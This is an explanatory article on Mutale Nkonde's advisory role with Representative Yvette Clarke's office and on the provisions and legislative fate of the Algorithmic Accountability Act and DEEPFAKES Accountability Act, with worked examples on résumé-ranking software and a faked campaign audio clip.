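# Mutale Nkonde, AI for the People and Yvette Clarke's bills on algorithms, deepfakes and facial recognition

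## Nkonde's work with Representative Clarke's office

Mutale Nkonde is a Zambian-born journalist and AI policy adviser who founded AI for the People, a US nonprofit focused on how AI affects Black communities. In 2019 she advised the office of Yvette Clarke, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, on three bills. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require large companies to check their automated decision systems for bias. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act would require people to label deepfakes, which are recordings or images that falsely appear to show someone saying or doing something. The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act would restrict facial recognition and similar technology in federally assisted housing. Congress passed none of them, and Clarke has since reintroduced all three.

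Clarke has been in the House since 2007. In 2019, her Brooklyn district included Park Slope and Crown Heights, and she sat on the Homeland Security Committee, as Frost reported in *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos* (2019). Nkonde was one of her constituents.

After a member introduces a House bill, the House numbers it and refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Most bills stop there because the committee never takes them up. If the committee does take up a bill, it can hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote on whether to send it to the full House. If the House passes the bill by majority vote, the Senate has to pass the same text and the president has to sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber override a veto. All of this has to happen within one Congress, a numbered two-year term. Unfinished bills lapse when the term ends, and a sponsor who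 wants to continue has to reintroduce the bill under a new number and start over. Clarke's first deepfake bill, like most bills, stalled in committee. She introduced it on 12 June 2019, and it reached a House subcommittee on crime on 28 June but went no further before the 116th Congress (2019–2020) ended. LegiScan's *US HB3230* lists its status as "died in committee".

### From Google to Clarke's office

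Nkonde began as a broadcast journalist and made documentaries for the BBC, CNN and ABC. She met Clarke in 2015, while working with Google's external affairs team in New York as a liaison to Black Girls CODE, a nonprofit that teaches programming. In 2018 she left Google for Data & Society, a New York research institute, to study how algorithmic systems affect Black people. From there she contacted Clarke's office to complain that software for sorting résumés, deciding bail and recognising faces was biased against Black people. By her own later account, she then worked with Clarke's staff on drafting the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Clarke introduced in April 2019.

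Other sources give different dates. *What Do We Know*, Data & Society's page for a 2019 talk, described her as a "senior tech policy advisor" to Clarke since 2016. *Mutale Nkonde*, a profile by Critical Race Digital Studies, dates her policy work in Congress from 2017. An acquaintance in 2015 is consistent with an approach about biased software in 2018. A senior advisory role from 2016, two years before she left Google, is harder to reconcile with those dates, and may be a generous description of knowing the congresswoman and talking to her about technology.

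The account written closest to the events gives Nkonde the most modest role. In *A Case for Critical Public Interest Technologists*, written nine days after the bill was introduced, Nkonde (2019) said she had joined a team briefing Clarke's office on facial recognition, bail tools and candidate screening, and on their effects on women, people of color, and LGBTQ and disabled people. She wrote that Clarke became the House sponsor "in part thanks to these conversations". This is a claim about helping to recruit a sponsor, not quite about writing the bill. A good briefing can persuade a member to sponsor a text that other people drafted, and this bill also had two Senate sponsors, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, with their own staff. Nkonde may well have done both, but the claim about drafting came after the 2019 essay.

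She kept working with the office after leaving Data & Society. In 2019 she began fellowships at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab. Clarke introduced the deepfake and housing bills that same year.

Much of her work in Washington was teaching. She founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of Capitol Hill briefings named after a NASA mathematician. Her reason is clear from an interview with MIT Technology Review for *Congress wants to protect you from biased algorithms, deepfakes, and other bad AI* (2019), in which she said that only "three or four members" understood the proposals. She planned to educate more of them so that the bills would gain cosponsors and move toward the political center until regulating the industry became "a no-brainer".

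At Harvard, Nkonde planned an ethnographic study of how congressional staff learn about AI policy, based on close observation of them at work. Data & Society's profile *Mutale Nkonde* announced the study for the 2019–2020 academic year, and Re-Imagine Europe's profile, also titled *Mutale Nkonde*, later described it as under way. She does not seem to have published it. The Berkman Klein Center's page *Mutale Nkonde* has a long list of her work and press appearances from 2019 to 2021, including an essay on facial recognition and a co-written article on disinformation. The list includes no study of congressional staff, though it may be incomplete. Such a study could have shown whether briefings like hers change what staff know.

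In May 2019, Nkonde published *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech*, a report for Data & Society, with Jessie Daniels and Darakhshan Mir. They argued that ethics programs, diversity in hiring and implicit-bias training were not enough to stop technology companies from building products that harm people of color. They wanted companies to learn how structural racism works in technology and commit to acting on it. The report is about company culture and does not depend on any bill, but anyone who agrees that these voluntary measures are not enough has a reason to want a legal duty as well.

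### Team member or leader

Descriptions of how large a part Nkonde played in the bills vary a good deal. Data & Society put her "on the team that introduced" the algorithm and deepfake bills. The Berkman Klein Center used nearly the same phrase and added the housing bill, as did Stanford PACS in its profile *Mutale Nkonde*. London Speaker Bureau, which hires out speakers, called her the "legislative lead" for the first two bills. Critical Race Digital Studies calls her "the lead advocate" for the introduction of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The Oxford Internet Institute, in its profile *Mutale Nkonde*, says instead that her organisation "launched by leading the advocacy" for that act.

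A legislative lead manages a bill from inside an office, a lead advocate pushes for it from outside, and a member of "the team that introduced" it might do either. That phrase is also loose, since only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Institutions usually get profile text from the person it describes, so the agreement among these five or six profiles mostly reflects Nkonde's own account.

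Clarke and her office have said little about Nkonde's work with them. Frost's report on the deepfake bill quoted both Clarke and her spokesperson, Sarah Sinovic, but did not mention Nkonde. In a statement from her office on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, Clarke called herself "an author of the Algorithmic Accountability Act". When the office announced the 2025 version of the bill, it quoted Nkonde as a supporter and did not describe any earlier role. These omissions are weak evidence about her role, because members of Congress seldom credit outside advisers in public and press releases rarely describe how a bill was drafted.

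Journalists provide better evidence, at least for two of the bills. Five days after the Algorithmic Accountability Act was introduced, MIT Technology Review reported that Nkonde "was involved in the process". In the same article she said that a bill on disinformation, including deepfakes, would probably follow soon, and Clarke introduced one eight weeks later. Nkonde seems to have known what the office was preparing, though deepfakes were in the news and others might have guessed as much. In July, Columbia Journalism Review reported in *Legislation aimed at stopping deepfakes is a bad idea* (2019) that she had advised Congress on the deepfake bill, and relayed her explanation of why its drafters had built on identity theft law. The magazine had no obvious reason to flatter her, since the article was hostile to the bill.

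There is less evidence for Nkonde's part in the housing bill, only her own account and profiles like those above. Her involvement is plausible, since she was working with the office at the time and facial recognition was one of her main subjects, but press reports from the time confirm her role only in the other two bills.

The evidence best supports describing Nkonde as an outside adviser, one of several people who worked on the bills with Clarke's staff. She may have led the advocacy for the first bill, but no source other than her biographies confirms this, and in an April 2019 essay she wrote of joining a team.

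Sources disagree about when AI for the People was founded. Nkonde gave the date as 2019 in her 2022 testimony to Congress, while Critical Race Digital Studies gives March 2020. The Oxford Internet Institute says the organisation took part in the campaign for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which is possible if it existed in early 2019. If it was founded in March 2020, all three bills were already before the House by then, and any work Nkonde did for them in 2019 was as an individual and a research fellow.

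The later date seems right for when the organisation began operating. At the beginning of 2020, Stanford PACS described AI for the People as something she "envisioned". The Council on Foundations, in its profile *Mutale Nkonde*, places her work on all three bills before she started the organisation, and the journalists who interviewed her in 2019 identified her by her fellowships. Perhaps she had the name and the idea in 2019 and began operating the next spring, which would explain both dates. Either way, credit for the 2019 work belongs to Nkonde, and her organisation's documented support for the legislation comes later.

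### The turn to film and journalism

Nkonde first intended AI for the People to be a policy organization. She changed her mind partly because none of the three bills got out of committee, and she decided that Congress would not act until more of the public wanted it to. According to Stanford PACS, the events of 2020 also changed her thinking. The pandemic pushed more of life onto digital systems while the movement for Black lives drew attention to racism, and Nkonde, a former television journalist, saw a new audience. In this view, communications work comes before policy and builds public support for it.

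The organisation therefore became a communications firm. According to Idealist's page *AI for the People Inc*, its mission was to use television, journalism and film to counter the idea that technology is neutral, and to teach policy makers and Black communities how technology affects civil rights. Nkonde won a New York Emmy in 2021 for a news segment about shareholders who were pressing companies over facial recognition. She followed it with a film on Afrofuturism and racism in technology. According to Stanford CCSRE's *Mutale Nkonde*, a project at Stanford used hip-hop culture to teach Black audiences how AI systems filter the political information they see.

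This was a reasonable response to a real obstacle, though it is hard to say whether it worked. The Emmy is evidence that television professionals admired the segment, but it doesn't show whether the segment brought any member of Congress closer to voting for a bill. More recently the organisation has moved back toward policy. Salzburg Global's profile *Mutale Nkonde* describes it as a global nonprofit that advises decision makers on responsible AI.

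### Testimony in March 2022

Nkonde returned to the Algorithmic Accountability Act in public on 1 March 2022, at a hearing of a House subcommittee on consumer protection. Clarke, Wyden and Booker had announced a rewritten version of the bill three weeks earlier, in the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022). The hearing also covered four other bills, on subjects that included surveillance advertising and the oversight of online platforms. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's notice for *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2022) lists Nkonde as one of four witnesses, with a policy analyst from Consumer Reports, a manager from the search company DuckDuckGo and an agent of the Florida state police department. Russia had invaded Ukraine five days earlier, and S&P Global (2022) reported that much of the discussion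 turned to the war. The bill never got a committee vote.

Part of her testimony was about feedback loops from historical data, which can form without anyone intending them. Suppose a lender has turned away creditworthy Black applicants and trains a model on its past decisions. The model learns to turn away similar people. Without loans, they never build the repayment records that would prove the model wrong, so the next model is trained on data with the same gap.

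She also raised discrimination in targeted advertising, which is harder for victims to notice than a rejected application because they never see the advertisement for the job or apartment. MIT Technology Review had reported in 2019 that Facebook's system for placing advertisements probably perpetuated discrimination in employment and housing, whatever audience the advertiser chose.

To explain what she wanted from government, Nkonde compared AI with food and drugs, whose makers must meet federal safety rules. She also called for access to source code.

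The bill she was supporting would not have provided that access. Under the 2022 text, companies would study their own systems and send summary reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which would publish part of the information. Clarke's office described the same arrangement when it announced the 2023 version, with a public repository at the FTC and 75 more staff to enforce the law. Researchers could search the repository but would have no right to inspect a company's code. The comparison with drugs is also overstated, because a drug company needs approval before it can sell a new medicine, while the bill gave the FTC no power to approve or refuse a system before launch.

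The missing code may not be a great loss. In a machine-learning system, the code mostly sets out how the model learns and runs, and ordinary code can produce a biased model if the training data are skewed. A researcher would usually learn more from test results broken down by race and sex. The bill did require companies to look for differences in performance between these groups, but outsiders would see only the summary, written by the company with the most to lose from it.

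Nkonde's thinking seems to have moved in this direction. In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, her 2023 statement to a Senate forum on AI, she proposed impact assessments (documented studies of a system's workings and risks) as "boilerplate language across all AI legislation", rather than asking for source code. She also asked Congress to pay for a class of civil servants who could interpret the assessments, which is sensible because the assessments can't protect anyone if nobody at the agency understands them. She also wanted federal standards that companies would have to meet before being allowed to enter the US market, which would be much closer to drug regulation than anything in Clarke's bill.

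When Clarke reintroduced the bill on 19 September 2025, AI for the People was one of six organisations that endorsed it, along with the civil rights group Color of Change and the Consumer Federation of America. In the announcement by the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2025), Nkonde said that the Act would let Americans ensure that AI systems work as intended and comply with US law. This is the clearest record from Clarke's own office linking the organisation to the legislation, and it records support for a bill six years after the first one. In 2019 Nkonde had expected the bills to move to the center as members learned more about them, but all 21 House cosponsors named in the 2025 announcement were Democrats.

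## The Algorithmic Accountability Act

Clarke has introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act four times, in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025, each time with a companion bill in the Senate led by Ron Wyden. The first version, on which Nkonde advised, was short and left most of the detail to the FTC. The sponsors rewrote the bill in 2022 and have changed it little since.

### The 2019 text

According to Jones Day's *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the 2019 text applied to companies within the FTC's jurisdiction that had more than $50 million in average annual receipts, held personal information on more than 1 million consumers or devices, or worked mainly as data brokers, buying and selling consumer data. Banks, government bodies and most nonprofits are outside the FTC's jurisdiction. A court that used software to set bail would therefore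 have had no duties under the bill, although bail software was one of Nkonde's complaints to Clarke's office.

A covered entity had to assess only its "high-risk" systems, but a system qualified if it met any of several criteria. One was posing a significant risk to privacy or a significant risk of biased decisions. Another was helping to make decisions with serious effects on people by evaluating sensitive parts of their lives, such as their health or their performance at work. A system also qualified if it used personal data about matters like race, religion, political beliefs or genes, or if it monitored a large public place.

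In the impact assessment, a company would have to describe the system, including its design, training data and purpose, and weigh its costs and benefits in light of that purpose. The company would also have to assess the risks to privacy and the risk of inaccurate, unfair, biased or discriminatory decisions, and explain how it planned to reduce those risks. A separate assessment covered privacy and security in high-risk information systems, which handle personal data but do not necessarily make decisions.

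The FTC would have had two years to turn these requirements into regulations. Companies would then have had to make reasonable efforts to address the results of their assessments, but they alone would have decided whether to publish them. The bill did not require companies to give the assessments to the FTC, although Crowell & Moring's *Algorithmic Accountability Act Reflects Growing Interest in Regulation of AI* said it did. The FTC could have treated a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, and state attorneys general could have sued on behalf of their residents. State laws would have stayed in force.

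The bill's weak point was that the FTC would have had no routine way to learn which companies had done an assessment, or how well. The agency could have punished a company for skipping one, but it would have had to open an investigation to find out.

### What the rewrite changed

The 2022 version based a company's duties mainly on the kind of decision its software was used for, rather than the kind of data involved. The duties applied to software used in a "critical decision", meaning one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, employment, essential utilities, family planning, financial services, health care, housing or legal services, or on their cost or terms. The FTC could add comparable services. Criminal justice was not on the list, so this version was even less likely to cover bail software than the earlier one.

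The thresholds also became more complicated. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) covers a company that uses software in critical decisions if it has more than $50 million in average annual receipts, has more than $250 million in equity value, or uses identifying information on more than 1 million consumers, households or devices to develop or run such systems. It also covers suppliers with more than $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity value if they sell or otherwise deploy software that they expect one of these larger companies to use in a critical decision. A company that met any of these tests within the previous three years still counts, and the dollar amounts rise with inflation.

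Covered entities would have to send the FTC a summary report before deploying a new system and every year after that. They would have to keep the full assessment themselves until three years after they stopped using the system. The FTC would put a small part of each report in the public repository and publish an annual overview of trends. At least 50 of its new staff would form a Bureau of Technology, and it could hire 25 more for enforcement. These additions address the detection problem in the 2019 text, since a missing report is much easier to notice than a missing private document.

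The FTC would have two years after enactment to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. The repository would open within another 180 days. If a president signed the bill in 2027, the public might have to wait until 2031 to search the repository.

The definitions and rulemaking duties in the 2025 Senate bill match the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) almost word for word, including the thresholds and the list of critical decisions. The 2025 House bill differs slightly, using the term "covered algorithm" where the Senate bill has "automated decision system", according to the section-by-section summary in Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*. The Senate term includes any software whose output serves as a basis for a decision, even a simple spreadsheet formula. The House term refers to machine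 learning, other AI and similar techniques, so it might not cover a crude keyword filter.

### Ranking résumés under the two texts

Suppose a retail chain with $2 billion in annual receipts gets 200,000 job applications a year. It buys software to rank them, and its recruiters interview only people near the top. The software comes from a small vendor with $8 million in receipts and data on 300,000 people.

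Under the 2019 text, the chain is a covered entity because of its receipts, and the software is high-risk because it predicts performance at work and affects who gets a job. The vendor is too small to have any duties. The chain would have to study the software for bias, but the text doesn't name the groups to compare or require a test on real applications. A careful employer might run the software on last year's applications and find that 30% of the men but only 18% of the women reached the interview pile, while a careless one might just write a few pages based on the vendor's assurances. The bill left the FTC to decide whether its rules would require more. The chain would have to reasonably address any problem it found, but it would not have to report anything to the FTC and could choose whether to publish the study.

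The 2025 Senate text would cover both companies, the vendor because its receipts exceed $5 million and it sells to a large employer. Before launch, the chain would have to evaluate the hiring process that the software replaces, including that process's known failures. It would consult its own staff and outsiders, such as advocates for affected groups, as far as possible. It would test the software before launch and again in use, compare the results, and check whether performance differed by race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics, including combinations of them. The chain would have to try to remove or reduce any likely harm it found, and record its reasons for any harm it left alone.

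But the chain has to check for group differences only where it has the information, and it can report that demographic data were too sensitive to collect. It also chooses its own measure of success. Suppose the vendor trained the software to imitate the chain's past recruiters, who preferred men. If success means agreement with those recruiters, the software could score equally well on men and women while selecting far fewer women for interviews. A test of "performance" alone might miss this, though an honest assessment of harm to applicants should reveal it.

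The FTC would at least have a chance to notice, because the chain's summary report would have to describe the measure, the test results, any differences between groups, the sources of the data, and the harms the chain had found and tried to reduce. One of the new bureau's technologists could then ask why the chain counted agreement with past recruiters as success.

The public would see much less. The chain's entry in the repository would give its name, the decision the software helps make, the data sources and types of performance measure where possible, any publicly stated prohibited uses, and a link to an appeal or opt-out page if it had one. The entry would not have to include test results, so a rejected applicant could learn that the chain used ranking software but not the 30% and 18% figures. Legisletter's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) describes companies as filing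 "public reports" with the FTC, which makes the bill sound more open than it is.

The applicant also would not gain a right to refuse the software or appeal its ranking. The chain must assess how far it offers such options, but it doesn't have to offer them. The bill has no private right of action, so the applicant could not sue under it and would have to rely on existing discrimination law. The Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke described the bill as "empowering consumers to make informed choices" about automation, which seems generous because many applicants would be unable to opt out.

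### Objections and the case for the bill

The most detailed early criticism came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of data and AI. In *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act*, its analyst Joshua New accepted that impact assessments could be useful but thought the 2019 bill used them badly.

New thought the definition of high risk was far too broad. A clothing shop that used data on its customers' gender to divide floor space between departments could have needed an assessment, although nobody was at risk. The rewrite largely fixed this, because allocating floor space is not a critical decision, whatever data the shop uses.

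He also saw no reason to aim the rules at large firms, since a small company can make an equally harmful decision. The rewritten bill only partly addressed this objection. It covers small vendors, and therefore some of the software that small employers buy. But an employer with $20 million in receipts could still rank applicants without assessing anything, unless it used data on more than a million people. It could send the FTC a report voluntarily. Sparing small firms a cost they may be unable to afford is a decent reason for the exemption, but it doesn't help the applicants they reject.

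New's main objection was that the bill singled out automated decisions. He argued that if a decision is risky, it should not matter whether a person or a program makes it, and that a special rule for programs would stigmatise AI. The sponsors kept the focus on automation, though companies replacing an older process would now have to examine the faults of that process too. New is right that a biased recruiter can harm an applicant as much as a biased program can, but programs are easier to test, which is a practical reason to treat them differently. A company can run 10,000 test résumés through a program overnight, changing one detail at a time to see what happens, which it can't do with a recruiter. A duty to test software therefore needn't imply that software is worse than people.

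New also raised some less well-known problems. Developers update software constantly, he argued, so requiring a new assessment for every small change would be unworkable. The later text calls for ongoing testing and annual reports, which better fits how companies build software. He wanted the FTC to publish guidance, and the later text requires the agency to provide templates and training materials. He also wanted companies to publish their assessments with trade secrets removed, which was more disclosure than the bill's sponsors sought. The summary reports and the repository partly meet that request.

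The sponsors did not adopt his main alternative, which was to make assessments voluntary and reward companies for doing them. If the FTC found that a system had harmed consumers, a company with a good assessment would get perhaps 30 or 60 days to fix it before facing enforcement. This might work for companies that already expect trouble from regulators, but it would probably do less about a company whose system nobody suspects, because that company has little need for protection.

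The case for the bill depends on the same difficulty of suspecting discrimination. Clarke said in 2019 that "algorithms shouldn't have an exemption from our anti-discrimination laws". Those laws already applied to employers that discriminate through software, but a rejected applicant rarely knows that software ranked her, let alone how it ranked other people, so she has little to take to a lawyer. Wyden, introducing the Senate bill in the Congressional Record (2019), called it "a critical first step" against biased algorithmic decisions. In Clarke's 2025 announcement, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America referred to an "information imbalance" between individuals and the companies using AI. That imbalance is a strong argument for making companies test and report, and it is also an argument for a more open repository than the one in the bill.

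### Four rounds in Congress

No version has received a committee vote in either chamber.

| Congress | Bill | Sponsors | Committee | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116th (2019–2020) | H.R. 2231 | Clarke and 31 cosponsors, all Democrats | House Energy and Commerce | Referral to subcommittee, 11 April 2019 |
| 116th | S. 1108 | Wyden and Booker, both Democrats | Senate Commerce | Referral, 10 April 2019 |
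| 117th (2021–2022) | H.R. 6580 | Led by Clarke, Democrat | House Energy and Commerce | Subcommittee hearing, 1 March 2022 |
| 117th | S. 3572 | Led by Wyden, Democrat | Senate Commerce | Referral, February 2022 |
| 118th (2023–2024) | H.R. 5628 | Led by Clarke, Democrat | House Energy and Commerce | Referral, September 2023 |
| 118th | S. 2892 | Wyden and 11 cosponsors, all Democrats | Senate Commerce | Referral, 21 September 2023 |
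| 119th (2025–2026) | H.R. 5511 | Clarke and 30 cosponsors, all Democrats | House Energy and Commerce | Referral, 19 September 2025 |
| 119th | S. 2164 | Wyden and 7 cosponsors, all Democrats | Senate Commerce | Referral, 25 June 2025 |

Support in the House has barely changed. ProPublica's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019* (2019) lists 31 cosponsors for the first bill, and LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists 30 for the latest, nine of whom joined after its introduction. In the Senate, the number of sponsors rose from two in 2019 to 12 in 2023 and then fell to eight. As of late summer 2026, LegiScan had recorded no action on H.R. 5511 or S. 2164 after their first referrals. Both will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

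The bill may have had more influence on other legislation. Section 207(c) of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a bipartisan privacy bill of 2022, took a similar approach. It would have required companies holding large amounts of personal data to assess algorithms that posed a "consequential risk of harm" and send the assessments to the FTC. One claim is that this section took its language from Clarke's bill, but the wording is different. Section 207(c) used the term "covered algorithm", had no category of critical decisions, and would have made companies submit the assessment itself rather than a summary. Showing that the language was borrowed would need evidence from the people who drafted the privacy bill. There are better signs of borrowing in the opposite direction, since Clarke's 2025 bill uses "covered algorithm" and defines it in much the same way.

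The privacy bill got further than any version of Clarke's bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. But it would have overridden many state privacy laws, and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, objected that it would weaken protections in California. The full House never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2023.

### State laws and the next Congress

Preemption has since become the main dispute in federal AI policy. Clarke's House bill would leave state, tribal, city and local laws in force, and so would the U.S. Senate version, under its last section. The federal rules would be a minimum, so a state could still give job applicants a right of appeal.

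Republican lawmakers, by contrast, were again circulating language in November 2025 to block enforcement of state AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). The next month, President Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) said the order "neutered" the states, though the privacy group EPIC disputes that a president has such power. EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). When it endorsed the latest version of Clarke's bill, EPIC noted that it had supported the bill since 2019 (EPIC, 2025).

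The most substantial proposal in Congress came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that a safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

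Trahan is a cosponsor of H.R. 5511, which may be compatible with the proposed preemption despite the apparent contradiction. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described the preemption as covering laws about AI *development*, while Clarke's bill is mostly about use. A state law on how employers use ranking software might therefore remain in force, but one requiring the vendor to test the software during development might not. Disputes over the difference would probably end up in court. Clarke's rules would take up to four years to come into force, so a three-year preemption enacted alongside them could expire before the federal protections began.

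Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counted 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races still open. From January, Democrats will control the committees where Clarke's bill has always stalled. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) judged that the result had upended Republican plans for preemption. But in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the new Congress could still produce a federal standard, and any bipartisan deal on one would probably involve some bargaining over state law.

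The Algorithmic Accountability Act is still unlikely to pass. Democrats controlled the House when Clarke introduced the first two versions, and in 2022 they had the Senate and the presidency too, yet neither version got a committee vote. Fifty-five senators are five short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills. Trump could also veto the bill, and given his executive order he would have little reason to sign one that expressly protects state laws.

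The bill will also have to compete with other AI issues for lawmakers' attention. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas as well as more legislation. But the campaign issues it identifies are job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, and it expects lawmakers to investigate chip exports, military AI, cybersecurity and the testing of frontier models. Its discussion of bias testing focuses on AI output that matches foreign governments' narratives, and it doesn't list discrimination in hiring or lending as a priority. The sponsors will first have to introduce the bill a fifth time, but a hearing or a committee vote now looks more plausible than at any time since 2022, and a sponsor might get parts of the text into a broader AI bill.

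## The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act

Clarke introduced her deepfake bill in June 2019, two months after the first Algorithmic Accountability Act, and again in 2021 and 2023. The bill would require people who make realistic, harmful deepfakes for the internet to label them, but it would not ban deepfakes. The latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023), is the most demanding.

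### What needs a label

The bill defines a deepfake broadly. It covers fakes made without AI, such as a doctored photograph, as long as they depend mainly on technical means rather than on another person's skill at impersonation, which excludes a radio impression. The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi that circulated in 2019 and made her sound drunk is harder to classify, because she did say the words, though not in that way.

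The labelling duty covers only deepfakes that a reasonable person would believe, given their quality and where they appeared. The deepfake must also show "material activity", meaning speech or conduct that causes or tends to cause harm to people or society, and the person shown must not have consented. Harm includes embarrassment, financial loss, incitement to violence and changing a policy debate. Deepfakes of dead people count only if they are likely to further a crime or improperly interfere in an election, official proceeding or policy debate.

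A video with sound needs a link or icon, at least one spoken notice, and a written notice along the bottom throughout. Both notices must describe what the maker altered. A still image or silent video needs the written notice and either a description or an icon. An audio recording needs a spoken notice at the start, repeated if the recording runs longer than two minutes. Anything with moving pictures must also contain content provenance (technical information showing how someone made or altered a file) or a similar technology. Oddly, still images and audio are exempt from this requirement, though they can deceive people just as well.

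The bill exempts parody, historical reenactments, fiction and anything else that no reasonable person would mistake for real. This exemption adds little, since the bill's definition already excludes fakes that nobody would believe. Other exemptions cover unfinished work, some editing of older films, and fakes that already have a more prominent warning. Federal employees would not have to label fakes they made for public safety or national security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found this exemption creepy in the 2019 bill. Read literally, the exemption removes only the spoken and visible labels, so a secret government video would still need provenance data unless the Attorney General excused that type of fake.

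### Penalties and lawsuits

Someone who left off the labels could face a civil penalty of up to $150,000 per record, whatever the motive. Prosecutors could also seek up to five years in prison if the person knowingly broke the rules in one of four situations:

- The maker intended to humiliate or harass someone with sexual imagery.
- The maker intended to cause violence or conflict, or to interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, and the fake posed a credible threat of doing so.
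- The maker was committing fraud, identity theft or a similar crime.
- The maker was acting for a foreign power that was trying to influence an election or policy debate.

The person shown could sue too, a right that the Algorithmic Accountability Act would not give to rejected job applicants. A successful plaintiff would get the greater of a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the maker's profits from the fake. The fixed sum would be $50,000 per record for harm or a tangible risk of it, $100,000 if the fake also showed extreme or outrageous conduct, and $150,000 for explicit sexual imagery meant to humiliate or harass. Fixed sums help because a victim may find it hard to put a dollar value on a damaged reputation.

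The bill would also extend the federal identity fraud law to some deepfakes used to impersonate someone. Nkonde, who advised on the 2019 bill, explained its use of identity theft law to Columbia Journalism Review, but no account of her role identifies a clause she wrote.

### Toolmakers, platforms and Homeland Security

Under the 2023 text, a company that sells a product it expects people to use for deepfakes would have to include a way to add labels and provenance data, and get users to acknowledge their legal duties. But the product would only have to offer the labels, so a user could leave them off. These duties apply to commercial development, so a hobbyist giving away free software would probably have no obligations.

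Platforms would need the ability to add labels and provenance data to deepfakes, and a system for detecting them. The requirement covers commercial sites and apps of any size where the public can post content, so a small discussion forum would need a detector too. The bill sets no accuracy standard for detectors and doesn't require platforms to remove or even label the deepfakes they find. The FTC could write more detailed rules and would treat violations by toolmakers and platforms as unfair or deceptive practices.

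The Department of Homeland Security would set up a task force to research deepfake detection and help other agencies adopt it. If the government developed a reliable detector, the president would normally have to try to make it available to platforms. The department would also run a program for platforms to warn each other and news organizations about malicious fakes. Each US Attorney's office would have coordinators to take reports of sexual deepfakes and deepfakes directed by foreign states.

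### A fake recording of a candidate

Suppose a local opponent of a candidate for governor uses voice-cloning software to fake a three-minute audio clip in which the candidate seems to accept a bribe from a property developer. The clip appears online a week before the election, and the opponent hopes it will change the result.

The clip needs a spoken notice at the start and another in its last minute, each with a short description of what the maker altered. A cautious maker might add a third notice between them, because a court might count the two-minute periods from the beginning. The clip needs no written notice or provenance data, since it has no pictures.

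If the opponent posts the clip without the notices, the candidate can sue, and so can the developer if he is a real person whose voice the opponent also faked. It is less clear whether the campaign organisation can. The 2021 text expressly allowed suits by affiliated organisations, while the 2023 text gives the right to "any person" shown in the fake but still mentions affiliated organisations when it sets damages. Voters who believed the clip have no claim. A court would probably regard taking a bribe as outrageous conduct, so the candidate would receive $100,000, or her actual losses plus the maker's profits if those were greater. The government could seek its own civil penalty. To send the opponent to prison, it would have to prove that he knowingly left off the notices, meant to interfere in the election and posed a credible threat of doing so. The threat would be difficult to prove if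 only 40 people had heard the clip.

If nobody can identify the maker, the candidate can bring an *in rem* action, a lawsuit against the recording itself, in the district where she lives. She must first make reasonable efforts to find the maker, including publishing a notice of the case. The court can then declare that the clip is probably false and lacks the required notices, and order the maker to give up any profits. It can't use this action to order a platform to delete the clip. A declaration would give journalists a court finding to report, but it would be unlikely to come before election day.

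If the maker is abroad, US criminal law still applies as long as the candidate is a US citizen or permanent resident, but arresting the maker would usually require another government's help. The candidate could sue the maker in the ordinary way if a US court had jurisdiction over the maker, and could otherwise use the same action against the recording.

### Three versions

The basic scheme has changed little since 2019. In the comparison below, BillTrack50's *US HR3230* is the source for the first bill's provisions, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances* (2021) is the source for the second's.

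| Bill | Mark in video | Toolmakers | Platforms | Cosponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3230 (2019) | Watermark | Must build in labelling features | No duties listed | 28 |
| H.R. 2395 (2021) | Watermark | Must build in labelling features; no enforcement agency named | No duties | 23 at introduction |
| H.R. 5586 (2023) | Content provenance or similar technology | Must build in labelling features; FTC enforces | Must be able to add labels and detect deepfakes; FTC enforces | 1 |

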